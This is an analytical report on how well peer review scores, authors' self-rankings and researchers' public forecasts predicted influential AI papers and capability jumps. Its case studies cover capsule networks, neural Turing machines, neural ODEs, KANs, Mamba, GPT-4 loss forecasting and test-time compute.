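The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers in 2014 fits an overall correlation of about 0.3. If that was the overall figure, accepted papers should have shown about 0.15, but the measured value was 0.05, two standard errors lower. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers therefore explains much of the weak result, though reviewers may also have been worse at telling good papers apart. Results from later conferences are closer to 0.15. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers and 0.085 to 0.103 for accepted NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023.

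Putting accepted and rejected papers together would avoid the restriction, but acceptance itself brings readers and citations. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by studying only rejected papers, 10,625 of them from ICLR between 2017 and 2024. Accepting 10% more papers by average score would have picked ones that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw from the rejected papers. Accepting only 1% more would have raised the advantage to 10.7 points. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the papers, but the advantage remained under several assumptions about the others.

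Wang also tested whether a lone enthusiast sees what the rest of a panel has missed. He ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average score. This did no better than the random draw. However, he measured average citation rank, so the test provides little evidence about whether lone enthusiasts are better at finding very rare breakthroughs.

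A paper can also be highly cited for a popular addition to existing work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) instead uses a measure of disruptiveness, meant to capture how far a paper turns later research in a new direction. Among more than 22,000 ICLR papers, average review scores had practically no correlation with this measure, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Either reviewers can't recognize such papers or the measure is too crude to identify them, and the comparison doesn't show which.

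### Authors' predictions about their own papers

Authors who submitted to NeurIPS 2021 tended to overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance, even though authors know their work better than any reviewer does. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) asked them, just after they submitted, how likely each paper was to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, although the survey reminded them that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions. The conference accepted 25.8% that year.

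The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Giving every paper a 25% chance, the usual acceptance rate, would score about 0.19. Authors invited to review for the conference did worse, scoring 0.36, as did those invited to supervise reviewers, who scored 0.33.

Comparing papers is easier, since general optimism cancels out. But when NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed about which was the greater contribution 32% of the time, so reviewer error doesn't explain all of the conflicts between authors and reviewers.

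Authors may still be better at predicting influence than at predicting acceptance. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own papers at ICML 2023, another leading conference, and counted citations over the following 16 months. They compared the citations of each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, then did the same using the reviewers' final scores.

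| | Average citations, highest paper | Average citations, lowest paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, authors' ranking | 27.36 | 13.82 | 13.54 |
| Accepted, reviewers' scores | 25.58 | 17.64 | 7.94 |
| Rejected, authors' ranking | 12.41 | 6.36 | 6.05 |
| Rejected, reviewers' scores | 9.99 | 9.15 | 0.84 |

Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage over reviewers may be due to one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first among their submissions but reviewers scored below the others. Those citations average 3.5 for each of the 280 authors in the comparison, so moving the paper from the low group to the high one widens the difference by up to 7 citations, more than the authors' entire advantage of 5.6. The result for rejected papers is more convincing because no single paper dominates it.

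Authors' rankings were also slightly better than review scores at identifying the most cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were some author's first choice, and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions. But 5 of the 22 were some author's last choice.

ICML planned to use authors' rankings of their own papers in its decisions for the first time in 2026. Ranking helps because authors can't claim that all their papers are the best. *Rejoinder* (2026), by the researchers behind the ICML experiment, is more cautious about asking authors to predict their own success, because it considers optimism and strategic incentives unavoidable. If a rule restricted powerful research, authors would instead gain by calling their most important project minor.

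### Rejected papers and later awards

Reviewers sometimes reject papers that are later widely cited. *ReviewGuard* (2026) follows 2,365 papers that a conference rejected and another outlet later published. About 12% of them received at least 120 citations.

The best-known case is word2vec, a fast method of learning word vectors from large amounts of text, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google developed in 2013. Reviewers at ICLR that year gave it "strong reject" ratings, according to CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*. Mikolov recalled that some researchers dismissed word vectors as a "hack". NeurIPS accepted the team's second word2vec paper later in 2013, and that paper won the NeurIPS Test of Time award in 2023, not the rejected one, as CSPaper claims. The rejection was therefore one committee's mistake, which isn't surprising given how often two committees disagree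 about the same paper.

A famous rejection also isn't always a mistake. In 2024, ICLR rejected Mamba, a proposed alternative to the transformer, and the transformer is still the standard design.

Test of Time awards go to papers from about ten years earlier that have had lasting influence. In 2025, ICLR gave its award to the Adam paper and named the attention paper runner-up. It had accepted both in 2015, so its reviewers had at least recognized them as good work. These awards can't reveal a conference's worst mistakes, the influential papers it rejected, because each conference chooses among papers it published. The PPO paper isn't eligible for any of these awards because no conference published it.

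The awards also honor influence of every kind. In 2025, NeurIPS chose Faster R-CNN, according to IntuitionLabs' guide to the conference. This method for finding objects in pictures shaped a decade of computer vision research, but today's language models don't use it. An assessor who predicted every award correctly would still have had to work out which winners would make general-purpose AI systems more capable.

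### Using review scores in an advance judgment

A correlation of 0.3 between review scores and later influence is of limited use for finding rare cases. If both follow normal curves across all submissions, an assessor who flagged the top quarter of papers by score would catch about 55% of the most influential 1%, compared with 25% by choosing at random. About 98 of every 100 flagged papers would fall outside the top 1%. Judging proposals without results, and judging capability instead of citations, would probably worsen both the catch rate and the share of flagged papers outside the top 1%.

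Scores could help an assessor decide which projects to examine first, provided the assessor never clears a project because of a low score. The average of several reviewers' scores is a better guide than any one score, but if the reviewers are all judging soundness, adding more of them gives a more precise measure of soundness, not of influence.

Asking directly about impact seems to help a little. In 2014, answers to the yes-or-no question about major impact predicted citations among accepted papers better than the quality score did. However, the two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for quality. By the formula for averaging reviewers, raising 0.27 to 0.55 would take about ten reviewers per paper instead of three.

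## Heralded ideas that did not raise capabilities as expected

Reviewers, journalists and prize committees sometimes expect a great deal from an idea that then changes little. These cases get less attention than famous cases of important ideas being overlooked. Hindsight distorts memories of them too, because once an idea has failed, people can easily believe they always doubted it.

A fair test of whether an idea was heralded uses evidence from the time, such as awards, press coverage, endorsements by prominent researchers and many follow-up papers. A simple test of whether it raised capabilities is whether leading AI models use it in 2026. This test is imperfect because companies publish few of their best designs, and an idea can be valuable in science without making general-purpose models more capable.

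| Idea | Published | Signs of high expectations | Disclosed use in leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine, differentiable neural computer | 2014, 2016 | Publication in *Nature*, press coverage | None, though attention reads information in a similar way |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | Geoffrey Hinton's backing, press coverage, many follow-up papers | None |
| Neural ordinary differential equations | 2018 | Best-paper award at NeurIPS | None in language models, but related methods generate images |
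| Mamba | 2023 | Award at the COLM conference, many follow-up papers | Some hybrid models |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | 2024 | Press coverage, many follow-up papers | None |

Early enthusiasm doesn't mean an idea will fail. In 2017, one of the transformer paper's reviewers called it the talk of the community, and the transformer raised capabilities far more than that community expected.

### Capsule networks

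A convolutional network can recognize an object anywhere in a picture, but it has to learn from examples what the object looks like when rotated or stretched. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried to build that knowledge into the network by replacing units that output a single number with capsules, small groups of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as size and angle.

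Each capsule i predicts the output of every capsule j in the next layer. Capsule j adds up these votes û, weighting each by a share c, and shrinks the result to a length below 1:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ

vⱼ = |sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²) × sⱼ / |sⱼ|

Each capsule starts by sending equal shares of its output to the capsules it feeds. Over several rounds of routing, it sends more to those that agree with its votes, as measured by a dot product.

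In an invented example, one capsule detects a loop and another detects a straight stroke. Both vote (2, 0) for the digit 9, because the positions of the loop and stroke fit the same 9. For the digit 6, they vote (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which cancel out.

| Round | Share sent to 9 | Length of 9 | Length of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, its error was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. The results on color photographs were a warning sign, because seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6% on a set of small photographs where a single residual network had reached 6.61% the year before. Sabour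 and colleagues explained that the backgrounds varied too much for capsules, which are meant to account for everything in a picture. They compared capsule research to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition at the beginning of the century.

By May 2018, *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) was already blaming slow routing for keeping capsules off large collections such as ImageNet. A more serious problem emerged in the evidence that capsules cope better with distortion. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, noticed that the original convolutional baseline lacked average pooling, a common step that averages each filter's response over the whole picture. They compared networks that all scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits:

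| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on distorted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

Removing the routing, the paper's central invention, improved the result. But Gu and colleagues found that some other parts of the capsule network were useful and also worked in ordinary networks.

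In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 designs to see whether capsules assemble parts into wholes. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, capsules in the middle layers routed to effectively fewer than two targets, so the routing hardly changed from image to image. By the fourth layer, only about 6 of the 16 capsules were active. The best capsule accuracy they found on ImageNet was 60.07%, while the best transformers and convolutional networks exceeded 90%.

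### Neural computers with external memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a network to a table of numbers that it could read from and write to. The network reads by taking a weighted average of the table's rows, as attention does. To write, it partly erases each row M(i), in proportion to the row's weight w(i), and adds new content:

M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

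The erase value e lies between 0 and 1, and a is the new content. If a row holds 4 and the network writes a = 7 with a weight of 0.9 and e = 1, the row becomes 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 1) + 0.9 × 7 = 6.7. The network finds a row by the similarity of its contents or by moving from the previous row. As with attention, ordinary training can adjust all these operations.

After training on sequences of up to 20 items, the system could copy 120 items with few mistakes, while an LSTM failed soon beyond 20 items. On a task that required recalling the next item in a list, the system made almost no errors after about 30,000 training examples, while the LSTM still made errors after a million.

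DeepMind's differentiable neural computer appeared in *Nature* in October 2016 as *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. Wayne and Graves (2016) described in *Differentiable neural computers* how it answered questions about family trees and the London Underground. Science News' *AI system learns like a human, stores info like a computer* contrasted it with route-planning apps that engineers have to program for the task, and Discover also covered it in *An Artificial Neural Network Forms Its Own Memories*.

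Other researchers had trouble getting these systems to work. According to *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018), the inventors of the first one had not released their code, and training sometimes failed in several public versions. *Neural Turing Machines* (2016), a later paper on copying tasks, noted that the design scales poorly because every step involves the whole memory. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) found that success depended on the random starting values, and that training took four times as long per example as with an LSTM. When answering questions, the system searched its memory only by content, although the part that tracked the order of entries accounted for half of its total memory use.

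*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) reports that its changes cut average error on simple questions about short stories by 43%. But the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, did better than a further improved differentiable neural computer in a comparison in *Differentiable Neural Computers with Memory Demon* (2022).

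The idea of giving neural networks an external memory was partly right. A transformer also looks things up in a store of vectors, but it keeps one set for every earlier token, so it doesn't have to learn where to write or what to erase. It can also process the whole text at once during training.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

A residual network changes its input in separate steps, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + fᵢ(xᵢ). Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the steps with a continuous path, where a network f determines the direction at every moment:

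dx/dt = f(x, t)

A standard equation solver then follows the path and adjusts the number of steps. If f(x) = −x and x starts at 1, then after one unit of time a single step gives 0, ten steps give 0.35, and the exact answer is 0.37. The user can trade precision for speed, and the memory needed for training doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The properties of neural ODEs were elegant but didn't solve a pressing problem for language models. Each solver step requires running the network again, and ordinary networks can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results. The continuous path also rules out some simple functions. A residual layer with F(x) = −2x turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. A neural ODE working on a single number can't do this, because the two paths would have to cross, and from the crossing point onwards they would be identical.

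Neural ODEs have had other uses. *Opening the Blackbox* (2021), which tries to make them faster, mentions their use in modeling probability distributions and data recorded at irregular times. *Interconnection and Damping Assignment Passivity-Based Control using Sparse Neural ODEs* (2025) uses them to control physical systems. In 2022, Ricky Chen, the first author of the 2018 paper, and several colleagues published flow matching, which trains the network f without running a solver. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use a closely related method, so neural ODEs did contribute to AI capabilities, though not to those of language models.

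### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

An ordinary network layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed curve. Researchers call a network of such layers a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In April 2024, Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which put a separate learned curve φ on every connection:

yⱼ = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ)

A small KAN can multiply two numbers exactly, because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Its first layer computes the sum and the difference, and its second layer applies the two quadratic curves. Liu and colleagues reported that KANs beat MLPs on small scientific problems and that error fell faster with size for KANs than for MLPs. If that faster fall had carried over to language, the compute-equivalent gain of KANs over MLPs would have kept growing with scale.

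Within three months of the release of KANs, *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared them with MLPs using equal numbers of parameters or FLOP. MLPs generally did better on images, language, audio and standard machine learning tasks, while KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas. Giving the MLPs the type of learned curves that KANs use removed that advantage.

Later results are mixed. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 collections of structured data. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but consistently better, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. A review, *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), covers uses from satellite traffic to the behavior of sand under load. KANs therefore seem useful in science, but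 these results are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. On a physics problem of finding the lowest energy, a KAN beat an MLP with default settings by 0.0009. Giving the MLP a better activation function and learning rate shrank the gap to less than 0.0001. Which network was ahead then depended on whether the researchers measured training in passes or seconds.

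### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

People who invent a method try many settings for it but may copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. The comparison then reflects tuning effort as well as the quality of the method, as it did with the optimizers whose reported gains shrank after proper tuning. Luck can also inflate gains. If the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 0.37 points above average. A team that compares its best run with a single baseline run will usually find an improvement even if its method does nothing.

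Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in the same Google codebase. They kept the training settings almost entirely fixed and tried to match either parameters or computation to a baseline with 223 million parameters. Most changes didn't help. These are some of the results:

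| Design | Final loss in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 1.838 |
| Switch Transformer, a form of mixture-of-experts | 1.758 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 1.863 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 |

The successful changes were mostly minor, needed more parameters or computation, or came from the codebase used for the experiments. Ideas from elsewhere may therefore have done worse because they were copied poorly. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The fixed settings may also have disadvantaged some designs. The researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline had reached 2.182 by then. They didn't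 tune the other designs this way.

A careful test at modest scale favored SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts, all of which have since become common in large open models. Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU and led the early mixture-of-experts project, co-wrote the paper, and his involvement may have given those two ideas a small advantage.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated an earlier test of Transformer modifications at Tencent, using 19 newer ones on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Even if all 19 had no effect, the usual 5% threshold would show at least one apparent effect 62% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁹), so they used a stricter one. Two modifications improved the model and five made it worse. One of the two that helped then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick,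 had raised the smaller model's average benchmark score by only 0.9 percentage points.

Small gains may still have been real. Seven changes that had looked at least slightly positive completed training at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline there. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune each change separately, and they accept that some of the changes that failed might help in much larger models.

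### Mamba

State-space models avoid the steep cost of self-attention on long texts. They keep a summary of fixed size and update it after each token, so their cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *Mamba* (2023) notes that earlier versions had done poorly on text, and introduces a model that decides what to keep based on what it is reading. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains the update in the later Mamba-2, which in simplified form is

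Hₜ = aₜ Hₜ₋₁ + new content

H is the summary, and aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input. If aₜ is 0.99 for 1,000 tokens in a row, about 0.004% of the original content is left. If aₜ is 0.9999, about 90% is left.

Mamba's developers claimed that it matched the modeling power of transformers and that its performance improved on sequences of up to a million items. ICLR rejected the paper, but COLM, a new conference on language models, gave it an outstanding-paper award later in 2024.

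The fixed summary has to hold everything the model may need later, which is the same problem that led Bahdanau to attention. In a 2024 comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, NVIDIA researchers found that pure Mamba models fell behind the transformer on tasks that required copying details from the input. A hybrid with a few attention layers did slightly better than the transformer on all 12 standard tests. AI21's Jamba, IBM's Granite 4.0 and several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models also combine Mamba and attention layers.

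The companies with the strongest models haven't disclosed whether they use anything similar. The idea is still useful, mainly because it reduces the computing resources needed to process and generate long texts. A compute-equivalent gain based on training compute barely captures this benefit.

### Early or wrong?

Supporters of a failed idea can always reply that it is too early to judge. Neural networks spent decades out of favor, and Sabour and colleagues made this comparison in their paper. The argument is worth taking seriously, but it applies equally to every failed idea unless something distinguishes the ideas that are only early.

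An idea that is ahead of its time usually lacks something that people can identify. For the neural language model of 2003, it was faster training. Neural ODEs partly fit this pattern, because flow matching later provided a way to train them with less compute.

Capsule networks did well on digits, worse on small photographs and very badly on ImageNet, whereas the vision transformer overtook convolutional networks once it had enough training images. Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite tests in which adding layers to capsule networks didn't improve their accuracy. Convolutional networks had benefited from far more engineering, which could explain part of the gap, but further work on capsules after 2017 did little to close it.

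Trouble with training is weaker evidence against an idea, since very deep convolutional networks were also hard to train before residual connections. Hyper-connections, which replace the single residual path with several, did badly in the Tencent tests, and training broke down at 3 billion parameters. But the tests' shared code didn't support the full version, and DeepSeek's mHC has since made the design more stable, so the idea may well have been early.

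Evidence that an idea's central mechanism isn't responsible for its results is more damaging. Capsule networks coped better with distorted digits once researchers removed the routing. This counts against routing as Sabour and colleagues built it, but leaves open whether some other network could assemble parts into wholes. A capsule network that kept improving with depth, or a KAN whose lead over an equally well-tuned MLP grew across several model sizes, would be good evidence that the idea was early. Some of these checks are easy to run. Anyone who doubted capsules in 2017 could have removed the routing, or added average pooling to the baseline, and retrained both networks on handwritten digits.

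## Researchers who foresaw a capability jump

Some researchers predicted large jumps in capability and left a dated record before anyone knew the result. Later recollections are weaker evidence. For example, Shazeer's 2017 proposal to replace Google's search index with a huge transformer is known only from a colleague's recollection. Specific predictions also count for more, since "bigger networks will work better" is much easier to get right than a numerical prediction.

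### Early confidence in large networks

In the introduction to their 2014 translation paper, Sutskever and colleagues wrote that if some setting of a large network's parameters solves a problem, and the labeled examples contain enough information to determine that setting, ordinary training will find it. They expected such a setting to exist for tasks that people can do very quickly. Presenting the paper that December, Sutskever concluded that training a very big network on a very big dataset guaranteed success.

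In an interview for O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Ilya Sutskever explained why he believed a neural network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to recognize objects. He reasoned that if a person can recognize an object in a fraction of a second, the brain has time for only a few steps in a row, each involving many neurons at once. Sutskever recalled that this belief had motivated his work on the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. He had no theory of why training succeeded, and he called its success an empirical fact in remarks quoted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*.

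The 2014 claim was right about the general direction, but it gave no date, network size or benchmark. Taken literally, it was also wrong, because ordinary training failed to find good parameter settings for very deep plain networks, even though such settings must exist. Kaiming He's team showed this a year later.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, says he made a similar argument in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" while at OpenAI. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei*, he recalled arguing that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things: compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, training time, an objective that keeps working at scale, and two things related to keeping the numbers in the network stable. Amodei dates the hypothesis to 2017, but also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the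 memo, which would make it mid-2018. No dated copy seems to be public, so outsiders can't check how confident he was. He recalls giving scaling only about a 50% chance in 2019.

### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released only the smallest version, which had 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

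Many researchers objected. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others argued that the decision mainly hurt academics who wanted to study the model's flaws, since a well-funded attacker could train a similar model.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest. Some of the harms came later, with stronger models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its systems, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them.

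OpenAI was therefore right about the kinds of misuse but probably too worried about this model. The warning is hard to judge, because the company gave no probability or date, and a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. OpenAI's evidence was text samples from a model that only its staff and a few others could run.

### Branwen's essay on scaling

The writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis* that simple networks would become steadily more intelligent as developers gave them more data and compute. The essay is usually dated May 28, 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, so it doesn't count as a prediction of GPT-3. Branwen also kept revising the text. One passage refers to "a quarter year" having passed since GPT-3, and another contains a note from October 2025, so the current wording isn't reliable evidence of what he thought in May 2020.

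Branwen admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 surprised him. He had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He knew of nobody who had predicted the size at which a model would learn new tasks from a few examples.

He did make forecasts about what would come next. He expected models with trillions of parameters to be affordable and useful, and many benchmarks to fall by 10 trillion, including WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. He also extended OpenAI's fitted curve to a hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, measured in petaFLOPS-days:

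GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

GPT-4: 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24

OpenAI never published a comparable loss for GPT-4, so nobody can check the second figure. That figure may be impossible to reach, because the curve has no term for irreducible loss. DeepMind's 2022 formula put the irreducible loss at 1.69, though for different text split into different tokens.

Branwen also overstated how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He wrote that it had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he had calculated the first number with base-2 logarithms, while the second uses natural ones. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.30, so the drop is only 25%. GPT-3's new abilities are more striking because they came with a much smaller improvement in loss than he thought.

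### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller runs

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss is the most precise success among these cases. As the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the developers trained smaller models by the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = a C^b + c

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. It made the forecast soon after the main run began, without using any of that run's partial results. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal code that it hadn't seen in training, was very close to the curve.

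They also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. The developers extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α C^(−k)

In an invented example, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the left-hand side by 40%:

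| Share of the final compute | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 2.76 | 6% |
| 1/10 | 1.66 | 19% |
| All of it | 0.99 | 37% |

The logarithm of the pass rate follows a regular curve, though someone who looked only at the smallest model's pass rate might have dismissed that model as useless. Forecasting from the curve requires smaller models that succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

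Another test, Hindsight Neglect, measures whether a model can judge if a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer.

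OpenAI published its forecasts together with the results, so outsiders can't verify when it made them or whether it also made forecasts that failed.

### Brown's case for thinking longer

Noam Brown argued publicly for more computation at answer time well before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In February 2023, while at Meta, he appeared on Imbue's podcast in the episode *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023). According to Imbue's published highlights, he pointed out that developers were scaling up the training of language models while the cost of running them stayed fixed.

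His evidence came from games. Brown's slides for a Stanford (2026) course recount that his poker program Claudico lost to professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus, its successor, spent much more computation on planning during play and won by 14.7 in 2017. It had other improvements too, so the evidence from Go is cleaner. The network in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played without searching ahead and 5,185 with search. By the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000:

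1 / (1 + 10^((5,185 − 3,055)/400)) ≈ 0.000005

When Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote that making such methods general might one day produce language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4, even if they were also 1,000 times slower and more expensive to run. He made the case again in a May 2024 lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*. By then he may have seen unpublished results at OpenAI, so his 2023 statements are better evidence of foresight.

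Brown was right that language models would benefit greatly from more computation per answer, but he didn't predict when or specify a method. o1's long chains of reasoning differ from a search through possible moves in a game. He later said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that he had been "convinced incorrectly" that the approach would take a long time to work out, while Sutskever had thought it might not be so hard. He also told Sequoia Capital that his team had been convinced the direction was promising, but the path had never been clear.

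Brown remembers a colleague who left OpenAI after the discovery but before the company announced o1. This person thought OpenAI was overestimating the discovery, and changed their mind only after seeing how people at a rival laboratory reacted. If the story is accurate, even a researcher with access to the early results could miss their importance.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI assigned Astra that level on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

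The warning was useful because OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. But it came only 25 days before the official assessment and concerned a nearly finished system that the company could test, so it is not evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen Astra's abilities when researchers first proposed the ideas behind it. "Cannot rule out" is also a weak prediction, since it would have been as true if Astra had stayed below the threshold.

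### Measured trends and private results

The more precise forecasts extended a trend that someone had already measured. OpenAI had loss curves from smaller models, and Branwen could use the curve OpenAI had published. Brown had numbers from poker and Go but had to assume the benefit would carry over to language. Sutskever had no such curve in 2014, though he had trained unusually large networks and seen them win.

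Private access also helped. OpenAI's staff could read GPT-2's output before outsiders could, and only they had the small models needed to make or reproduce the GPT-4 forecast.

These researchers mostly predicted that a known method would keep improving with more compute. None of them picked out a new architecture or training algorithm from its description and forecast how much compute it would save. Brown came closest, because his prediction depended on a general way for language models to use much more computation per answer, which nobody had yet found.

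### Their failed predictions

The same people and organizations also made predictions that failed, at least in part:

| Source | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | Compute for the largest training runs might well keep doubling every 3.4 months for a while | GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017 |
| OpenAI, January 2020 | Developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models | DeepMind showed in 2022 that data should grow equally fast |
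| Branwen, 2020 | GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race | Large companies were racing to build such models by 2023 |
| Branwen, May 2022 | Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Google released a public chatbot in March 2023 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Anthropic reported a share of over 80% for its own code in May 2026 |

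Amodei and Danny Hernandez had hedged the first prediction. At the earlier rate of growth, compute would have increased more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. The exact wording of Branwen's 2020 prediction may date from later, but he would have had little reason to add a wrong forecast afterwards.

Four of the five errors were about how much companies would spend, what they would release or how fast they would adopt AI. OpenAI's advice on larger models was the only purely technical error. A forecaster can apparently understand how models improve and still misjudge what people will do with them.

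Amodei disputes that his forecast failed, and told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers. But Anthropic's figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is for code the company accepted into its products 14 months after he made the forecast. The share of all lines written may have been higher, and he didn't originally specify which code he meant.

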